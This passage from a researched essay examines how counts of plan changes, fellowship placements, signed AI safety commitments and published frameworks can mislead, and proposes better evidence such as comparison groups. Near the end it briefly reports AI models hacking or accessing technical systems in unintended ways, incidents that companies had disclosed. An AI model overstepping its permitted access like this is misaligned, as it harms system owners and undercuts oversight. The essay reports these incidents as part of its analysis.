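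This could mislead a team deciding how to spend a year. Suppose improving a general career guide would lead to 100 career changes worth 1 each, while giving specialist advice would lead to five worth 100 each. The advice would do five times as much good, but with ratings capped at 10, the guide would score 100 and the advice 50. If three of the five people took more than a year to change jobs, the advice would score only 20.

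80,000 Hours dropped the target halfway through the year. It concluded that it would have been more effective for several months if it had moved earlier from improving its career guide and general-interest articles to specialist content. Web traffic rose by 80%, but the number of people reporting smaller changes, rated 0.1 or 1, from the career guide stayed flat.

This was a fairly mild failure. Nobody inflated anything, and the staff noticed the problem within months, probably in part because they were also watching the changes rated 10. They added ratings of 100 and 1,000, which fixed the cap but made the total depend heavily on a few judgements, since a single change rated 1,000 could outweigh a year of ordinary ones. The standards behind these judgements also shifted. In 2018 the staff's standard for a 10 gradually rose, and they later estimated that this made the year's reported number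 of such changes about 20% too low.

The count also depended on who filled in 80,000 Hours' survey. People who had changed their plans were much more likely to complete it if they subscribed to the charity's newsletter. In April 2019 the charity removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% for eight months. That change could lower the count without affecting anyone's career.

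A more serious problem came to light in 2019, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without the charity. Some described a much smaller role for the charity than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The charity rechecked its records and found that five changes it had rated 100 or more no longer met the standard. It decided it had been too credulous, especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed careers through other contacts.

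Cotra's correction came only from asking better questions. Someone who is grateful for good advice may sincerely say it changed their plans, but give a different answer when asked what else was influencing them at the time. The 2017 target didn't cause this error, which remained after the target was dropped.

Many donors hadn't found the old total useful, and it often hadn't helped staff set priorities. 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff member's year on two replacements. One was a set of fixed criteria that staff could apply quickly and consistently to a wide range of plan changes. The other was a deeper investigation of the few changes that accounted for most of the expected value, including what else had influenced them and what would have happened otherwise. When 80,000 Hours described the two systems, it hadn't finished implementing the criteria and didn't know how well their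 results would track the most valuable changes. It also thought that the two systems together still missed a substantial part of its impact.

### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

Fellowships and courses that train people for AI safety work have the same problem, and they have become a large part of the field. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 of them. These included MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with established mentors; the course provider BlueDot Impact; and AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and seems to be the oldest. She used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked each figure against the live web page. By her count, at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

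None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned at random. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, two printed caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The programmes that mentioned the counterfactual had asked their own participants to estimate it.

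The audit covers only what programmes make public, and some have unpublished evidence. ML4Good, which runs training camps and wasn't among the 17, responded by releasing an assessment previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim to provide one for its next cohort.

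The best-known placement rates are hard to interpret without this information. Two of the rates below come from fuller accounts: an alumni survey by MATS (2024) and BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 course.

| Programme | Headline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Any retrospective or impact report; the figure appears only in recruitment posts |
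| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Any retrospective or impact report; the figure appears only in a donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact, general claim | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | A definition of such roles, the number of graduates and the method |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 37% of students now work on AI safety | A comparison group |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% of respondents do alignment work | Answers from more than half of the alumni, and a comparison group |

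MATS published its response rate, so readers can work out how much the missing answers could change the result. The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Fifty-six of the 72 (78%) were doing alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend. The rate among all alumni would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work and 90% if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely. The 78% combines 49% who had jobs or internships with 29% who were doing research independently.

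The survey also asked alumni what would have happened without MATS, and 78% of those who replied said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This figure combines two quite different answers. In addition, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters reads this as a sign that MATS picks people who were already on their way into the field, and may be reporting the quality of its selection as the effect of its training. That is possible, but alumni who would have come unpaid may still have needed the mentoring.

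BlueDot's study of its 2022 course shows how much a count of career changes can fall once students' earlier work and plans are considered, even without a comparison group. BlueDot offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 per student. Its staff later looked up each former student online and sent out a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 were working more or less full time on AI safety. But 18 had been doing so before the course, which leaves 105. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course.

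At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is roughly £1,200 for each former student now in the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure would be cheap for a career in AI safety, so the course may well have been worth running. But 20 could be too low, since some of the 85 might have given up without the course. It could also be too high, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a much more prominent subject and some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. About 108 of the 450 applicants got no offer. BlueDot could have looked them up in the same way to learn roughly how many had entered the field on their own.

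In January 2026, Christopher Clay released the widest survey of alumni, a dataset of 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships. Clay tentatively estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged many cases by eye. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, and people in the field disagree about whether such jobs help at all. Clay described the figures as directional and said the question most worth answering next was what alumni would have done without the fellowships.

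About 21.5% of the people in the dataset had done at least one other fellowship, which roughly indicates how much double counting would result from adding up all the programmes' alumni.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the estimate least flattering to itself. BlueDot had raised $35 million when it published the 25% figure without a method. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a plausible explanation, which was that AI Safety Camp needed the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, while the others had little incentive to commission one. If so, programmes publish little partly because their funders will pay without it. (Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated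 MATS in detail but had not published the results.)

### When a placement adds someone to the field

Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth only if the person would not have got the post without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have filled it with someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme has moved someone into a job without adding anyone to the field.

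Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 of them have AI safety jobs eighteen months later. If 50 of those 80 would have found such jobs anyway, the programme brought in 30. If employers would otherwise have filled 20 of those 30 posts with equally good candidates, the field has gained 10 people. The placement rate would be 80% whether the field gained 10 people, 60 or none.

None of the programmes in the audit had published anything on the second condition. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close, by saying that employers weren't otherwise considering 15 people it had headhunted. Evidence on this has to come from employers, but it needn't be expensive to collect. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person hadn't applied and who the other finalists were.

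The second condition is more likely to hold for some alumni than for others. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started an organization, and these people create posts instead of taking existing ones. An employer may also create a job because a good candidate has appeared, which is common in a young field. But if many qualified people are competing for a fixed number of junior posts, another graduate mostly displaces someone else.

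The available evidence suggests junior research posts are closer to the second situation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. By one estimate, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 staff in total in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, and 600 of the 2025 staff did technical work.

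That headcount is rough because it comes from a list of organizations with estimated staff numbers. It leaves out university researchers who do relevant work under another name, and it includes some people who work mostly on other subjects. Apart Research, which runs one of the programmes in the audit, is listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Some fellows also attend more than one programme, and others go on to degrees. Still, organizations with about 1,100 staff in total seem unlikely to be able to hire most of a single year's fellows.

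In late 2025, John Teichman of the MATS fellowship interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the main shortage was of senior researchers to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision drops, so organizations hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Many interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, because AI systems were taking over routine tasks and experienced engineers used those systems better. Teichman describes the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose whom to interview. But MATS has no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that makes its own graduates harder to place.

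A fellowship that adds nobody to the field may still save employers a good deal of searching. Teichman's interviewees relied above all on recommendations from people who had worked with a candidate, because hiring mistakes are so costly to them. A fellowship gives mentors several months to observe a candidate. Thomas-Walters accepted this point when someone raised it, and suggested asking hiring managers what finding the same person would have cost them.

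Some critics argue that the programmes train the wrong people. By one count, about seven fellowships for non-researchers will produce roughly 300 fellows in 2026, far fewer than the research fellowships. Żurek finds that organizations struggle to hire experienced operations managers, grantmakers and people who can run training programmes. Many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. People also commonly use research fellowships to show employers that they know and care about the field, so someone with other skills may have to compete as a researcher first.

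One experienced recruiter gave a reasonable defence of the research route, replying that technical people can learn to manage, whereas a manager without technical understanding can't easily learn enough to set research priorities. This applies to people who lead research teams, but much less to a head of operations or a political organizer. Research fellowships may be common simply because researchers founded them and students want to attend them, so the imbalance isn't good evidence that anyone has been trying to raise the count of people trained. Still, that count is a flawed measure because it would rise by the same amount whether the next fellow was a junior researcher or the operations chief that an institute had spent a year looking for.

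### Applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to test the first condition. Most of these programmes score their applicants and reject the great majority, so they already have the names and scores of people who almost got in. The method, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a sharp difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

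A hypothetical fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Eighteen months later, 75% of those it admitted work in AI safety, compared with 30% of those it rejected. Most of this 45-percentage-point gap could exist without any training, because the fellowship chose the stronger applicants. But if the share working in AI safety rises gradually with the score, reaches 50% just below 70 and then jumps to 60% at 70, that jump of 10 percentage points is the estimated effect of admission for applicants near the cutoff. To measure it, an analyst fits one curve to the results below the cutoff and another to those above it, then calculates the gap between the curves at 70.

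The method assumes that scores are poor at separating applicants who score similarly, and there is some evidence for this. In one retrospective exercise, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale of promise. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who had done best had first been judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

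Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the decision as the main outcome and publications as a second. Both are mostly visible online, so no survey is needed. Because the scores already exist, a programme could study past cohorts without changing anything for the current one. It would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis for using their data this way, since they supplied it for a different purpose.

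The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose the true placement rates are 60% with the programme and 50% without it. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The first bracket reflects the significance level and the power, and the second reflects the random variation in the two groups. The required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

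| Placement rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 |

Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 scholars for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs. With 14 fellows per cohort, LASR Labs would need 28 cohorts to reach 385 fellows, even if every fellow counted as being near the admission cutoff. Regression discontinuity requires more than 385 people in each group because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score, and admission and score are closely correlated. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle, the analysis needs about 2.75 times as many people as a randomized comparison, or roughly 1,060 in each group.

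No single programme is likely to manage this soon, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several. A pooled study could show whether such programmes work on average, though not which ones work. Failing that, a programme could compare its fellows with its near misses and accept a rougher answer. One participant in the debate, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, worried that readers would take a small study that found nothing as proof that a programme had failed. Another pointed out that this would be a statistical mistake, because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. Both are right, and a study with only 30 people per group would make that mistake likely.

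Several other things could distort the comparison. Many applicants who narrowly miss a place will attend a different fellowship, so the study would measure the programme's advantage over its rivals more than the effect of training. Rejection might discourage people who would otherwise have persisted, which would make the programme look better than it is. Someone with experience of hiring panels warned that panellists can use the same label for different qualities, so a score of 70 doesn't mean the same thing in every round. Some programmes also have no fixed number of places. ML4Good sometimes accepts everyone who meets a certain standard, although the person who described this expected little difference between the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates.

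### Speed, mentors and a few outstanding people

Kidd's main reply was that Thomas-Walters had misjudged the goal. MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only those who would otherwise never have entered the field. It picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a job instead if they had a better offer.

Thomas-Walters answered that this made the test easier, because outsiders can also see how long someone takes to find a first job in the field. The programme could compare how long its fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected took to find one. The evidence on speed is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Those numbers are modest if speed is the main benefit, although they cover publications rather than careers. 80,000 Hours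 had also found that it overvalued such gains, because it ignored what people would have learned in the time they saved.

Kidd's other objections were mostly to a randomized trial that another participant had suggested. In the trial, MATS would choose by lottery among its best applicants and follow both those it accepted and those it turned away for several years. Kidd replied that mentors volunteer their time, that they choose the fellows themselves, rather than leaving it to the staff, and that the best mentors will work only with the best candidates. Strong mentors are rarer than strong fellows, so a trial that annoyed them could do lasting damage. The most important results, such as new organizations and leading positions, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also expects AI as capable as people within a few years, and so considers every cohort too valuable to use for an experiment.

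These objections to a lottery are serious, but they apply much less to a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because no mentor has to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort gets worse. If time is short, that favours the study that can start now. The waiting period is also less of a problem, since fellows who finished two years ago have already had their 18 months. The role of mentors does create a technical problem, because a programme with 50 mentors may have 50 admission cutoffs. If the programme kept the rankings, a study could still compare the fellows each mentor took with the candidates that mentor ranked next.

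Kidd was open to other forms of evidence, including having a panel of experts judge fellows' research at the end of the programme, and acknowledged that MATS might be doing harm by choosing fellows badly. A less cautious participant said that the programmes obviously work and that the money for evaluation should go instead to a talented manager with "a short-term performance metric" and a personal incentive to raise it. That would speed up decisions, but it would also make the metric a target before anyone had checked that it tracks the goal.

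The hardest objection to answer is that a few people may account for most of a programme's impact. Someone at MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact of its summer 2023 programme. A participant with experience at ML4Good said ML4Good runs its camps mostly for the best three people, who often seem to achieve more than the other twelve combined. These people score far above the admission line, so a funder would learn almost nothing about them from a study of near misses.

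Thomas-Walters replied that such applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A programme may therefore make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff, even if each of them achieves less. The near-miss comparison would help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but Thomas-Walters accepted that it might not show whether the fellowship should exist.

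As a rough illustration, suppose that 59 of 60 fellows would each contribute 1 unit of value per year in the field and the other would contribute 50. Suppose also that the programme gets the outstanding fellow started six months sooner, which is worth 25 units, and raises each of the others' chances of a five-year career in the field by 10 percentage points, which is worth 59 × 0.1 × 5 = 29.5. The two effects are about equal, but the near-miss study could detect only the second. The first would be far larger if the outstanding fellow would never have entered the field without the programme, and zero if that fellow would have started on the same day anyway.

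Nobody can settle this with a placement rate, because it gives the sixtieth fellow the same weight as everyone else. The deeper investigations that 80,000 Hours adopted in 2019 suit such cases better, and MATS already has promising candidates for them. One respondent to its 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like their research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. These answers could be accurate, but Cotra found that the impact claimed in this kind of first-hand testimony shrank under closer questioning. An investigator could ask the founders what else they were considering at the time, who else was encouraging them, and whether they had already met their co-founders.

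## Counting signed commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust at the White House's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The number of signatories is much more reliable than a placement rate, because anyone can look up who signed. But it would have risen from 7 to 16 even if none of the companies had changed how it built AI.

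### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a company's leaders knew what a text contained and thought they would be better off signing than refusing. A refusal is often more informative. Meta's refusal to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 made it fairly clear that the Code required something Meta didn't want to do. If every company signs, either the campaign has persuaded them all or the text requires very little, and the number of signatures is the same in both cases.

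Seeking more signatures favours weaker commitments. Suppose 16 companies differ in the strictest text they would sign, with their limits spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. A text of strictness s then gets about 16 × (1 − s) signatures. If every signatory complies, the total effect is about 16 × s × (1 − s). This is highest at s = 0.5, where eight companies sign and the total is 4. A text that all 16 will sign can be no stricter than the least willing company's limit, which is on average 1/17, or about 0.06, so the total falls to about 0.9. A campaign that counts signatures will choose the second text, although the first has about four times the effect.

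The example ignores that companies are reassured when every rival makes the same promise, and that a government could tighten a weak text later. It also overstates the effect of the strict text, since each company's limit may be what it already planned to do, in which case neither text changes anything.

Adding signatories doesn't always weaken commitments. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the leaders could have signed and had almost no obligations. When the second group joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

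### Joint statements by campaigners

Safety groups face the same choice when they write statements for one another to sign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

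In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the letter. The statement named the danger but included no specific request. It probably did more than the letter to make the subject respectable, partly because those three could sign it.

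A signed statement can also omit the danger its signers worry about. In one reported case, about ten groups that worry about human extinction co-signed a text that named no risk. A group may have decent reasons to do this, such as wanting allies who care about other harms or thinking that lawmakers stop reading at the word "extinction". But a lawmaker who read only that text would not have learned what the ten groups feared, and could have satisfied it with a measure that did nothing about extinction. Each group could still list the statement in its annual report as a coalition it had joined.

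Ten signatures from groups that already agree are weak evidence of progress. A change of position by someone outside the coalition would be stronger evidence, as would an official quoting the statement when explaining a decision.

### What companies disclosed after 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria, drawn from the wording of the eight White House commitments. A company got a point for each criterion that its publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

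The averages for single commitments are more revealing than the overall score.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies describe what their models can do |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
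| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangers) | 35% | Only two companies covered every risk on the list |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored 0% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The 17% average includes a score of zero on this commitment for Palantir, a data analysis company. One of the paper's tables gives Palantir 100%, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest score.

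The row on sharing information contains a small, perhaps unintended, case of Goodharting. All 16 companies met the criterion of joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, so a count of memberships would have shown complete success. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information through separate agreements that let the institute test their models.

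These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ a good deal from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details to itself and score zero, while another could earn the point with a policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues, who chose this method partly for fairness, acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. A company could therefore raise its score considerably just by publishing more on its website.

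Vague wording made the commitments hard to score consistently. Two researchers separately scored every company on every criterion and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Random answers would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues cite the commitments' ambiguity as a core reason for the disagreements. For example, one commitment promises "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" but sets no standard for either. Meta earned the point on children for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If two researchers with the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the scores, a critic will find it hard to show that a company has broken its word.

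### Whether signing made a difference

The 53% average also doesn't measure the effect of signing, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023 or scored similar companies that never signed. Some of the points were surely easy to earn, because a company that sells a model will describe the model's capabilities whether or not it promised the White House to do so.

A comparison group would make the effect of signing simple to calculate. Suppose the signatories' average had risen from 40% to 53%, while the average for similar companies that didn't sign had risen from 30% to 40%. If the signatories would have gained the same 10 points without signing, then signing would account for 3 of their 13 points.

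The closest comparison in the real data is between companies that signed at different times. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

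Their figures offer another hint that they are right. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, below the second group's average. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Still, the early signatories were mostly large developers with safety teams and people to write documentation, so most of their lead probably existed before they signed.

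### A voluntary scheme with a comparison group

Researchers have studied one older scheme much more thoroughly. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later introduced Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. For its first decade or so, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

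*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. Once the programme was running, members improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a member could have truthfully reported progress since joining.

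Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an industrial accident by about two thirds. Perhaps members took accidents more seriously because one disaster damages the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did. If so, AI companies may keep promises to prevent conspicuous incidents more reliably than less visible promises, such as guarding model weights.

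Companies that sign commitments are not necessarily more careful than those that don't. In the chemical industry, the worse performers were more likely to join voluntary programs, although in AI the better ones seem to have signed first. Researchers could study the chemical industry because a US law required plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners had joined a program. AI safety researchers have no comparable register of how companies behave.

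### Frameworks written after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Outsiders could easily check at least one of these commitments, which was that each company would publish a frontier safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by the time of Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), though not all twelve were among the original 16.

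Stelling and colleagues scored each document on 65 weighted criteria to find out what it commits the company to. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. If one company scored 50% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and 0% on the second, and another did the reverse, each would average 25% but the peer ceiling would be 50%. The actual peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

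| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards against the risks) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI, but a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

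Most of the frameworks leave companies free to decide later on major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. In its April 2025 revision, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

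Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, without clear justification. Companies have good reasons to revise these documents, since they wrote the early versions before anyone had much experience with the capabilities they cover. But without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of the commitment. A campaigner who counts published frameworks would still count twelve even if all of them had become weaker.

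The scores measure only what companies promise. A company might run a stricter process than it has written down, or write an excellent framework and ignore it under pressure from a competitor. A safety organization that used these scores as a target would have much the same problem as with disclosure, because a company can add a paragraph to a document more easily than it can change how it releases models.

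### From voluntary framework to legal duty

Campaigners still have a good case for seeking commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires an outside evaluator, its rivals can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. Commitments also give critics a text to cite, and neither set of scores could exist if the companies had signed nothing.

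The strongest part of the case is that voluntary frameworks became a basis for law. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification, which partly answers the complaint about unexplained revisions.

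The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing also changes how the regulator deals with a company. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and has told them they can count on "increased trust".

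Nobody knows whether California and the EU would have passed similar rules without the earlier promises. The promises probably helped, because companies find it hard to oppose a duty to publish something they already publish. But if a law holds companies to their own frameworks, any weaknesses in those frameworks become weaknesses in the law. The law may even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking a precise commitment, while a commitment to act "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The EU's approach has less of this problem because the Code sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

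Commitments can also take the place of a law. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and there is still no such federal law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the most recent American pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that President Trump continues to oppose.

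### The 2026 Accord

That pact is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
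- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the Accord, which covers his own industry (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He called it a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which fairly describes a text written for broad agreement. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code the year before. The Accord has no penalties, and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

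Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text. The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies are careful. Microsoft had scored 73% on the 2023 commitments, ahead of Meta at 67% and Nvidia at 50%.

This count also lacks a baseline. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. When a company repeats an old promise, the number of signed commitments rises even though the company has promised nothing new. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. It did so without the Accord, and the halt probably cost it more than anything the Accord requires.

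The Accord became easier to check on 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines. The last two columns below suggest how a company could meet each one with little effort, and what would be better evidence of change.

| Deadline | Commitment | Cheap way to meet it | Better evidence |
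|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team | The team delays a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with a narrow scope | The auditor chooses what to examine and publishes the failures it finds |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Publish general aims | The company meets dated steps, or explains why it missed them |
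| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down current practice | A model fails the standards and the company holds it back |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Hold one meeting, or only aim to | The committee orders a change and checks that it happened |

The dates are an improvement on the September text, which had none, but there is still no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet. On 1 January, a safety organization might truthfully report that six leading AI companies have external auditors, even though those auditors might not have examined anything yet.

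The events in the last column are better evidence because the company has to give something up for them to happen, so it is less likely to stage them for show. Some of them could still have happened without the Accord, as OpenAI's halted rollout did. A company's own records would help if they showed that an audit finding or a decision by the new committee led to the delay.

Under the Accord, companies are also to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and these intrusions can be counted. Anthropic has reported four, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. The number of intrusions measures risk reduction more directly than the number of auditors does, but it is easy to misread. Better monitoring would probably raise it at first, and a company could lower it by searching less thoroughly. A fall would be good news only if the auditors confirmed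 that the company was still searching as thoroughly as before.

Because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, they could serve as a rough comparison group for the six companies that did. If both hire external auditors and set up board committees by the end of January, the Accord probably made little difference to those steps, unless the two were copying the signatories. If only the six signatories take these steps, that would be some evidence that signing mattered. Two companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, but checking would take an afternoon.

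## Counting bills introduced and laws passed

A bill's value as evidence about future risk depends on how far it has progressed. It may be a text that one lawmaker filed yesterday or the basis of a rule that regulators have enforced for years. Advocacy groups report bills and laws because these look like better milestones than signatures, since a state can fine a company for breaking a law, while the Accord has no penalties.

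| Stage | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate drafts a text | Somebody has worked out which office would do what | Whether any lawmaker wants it |
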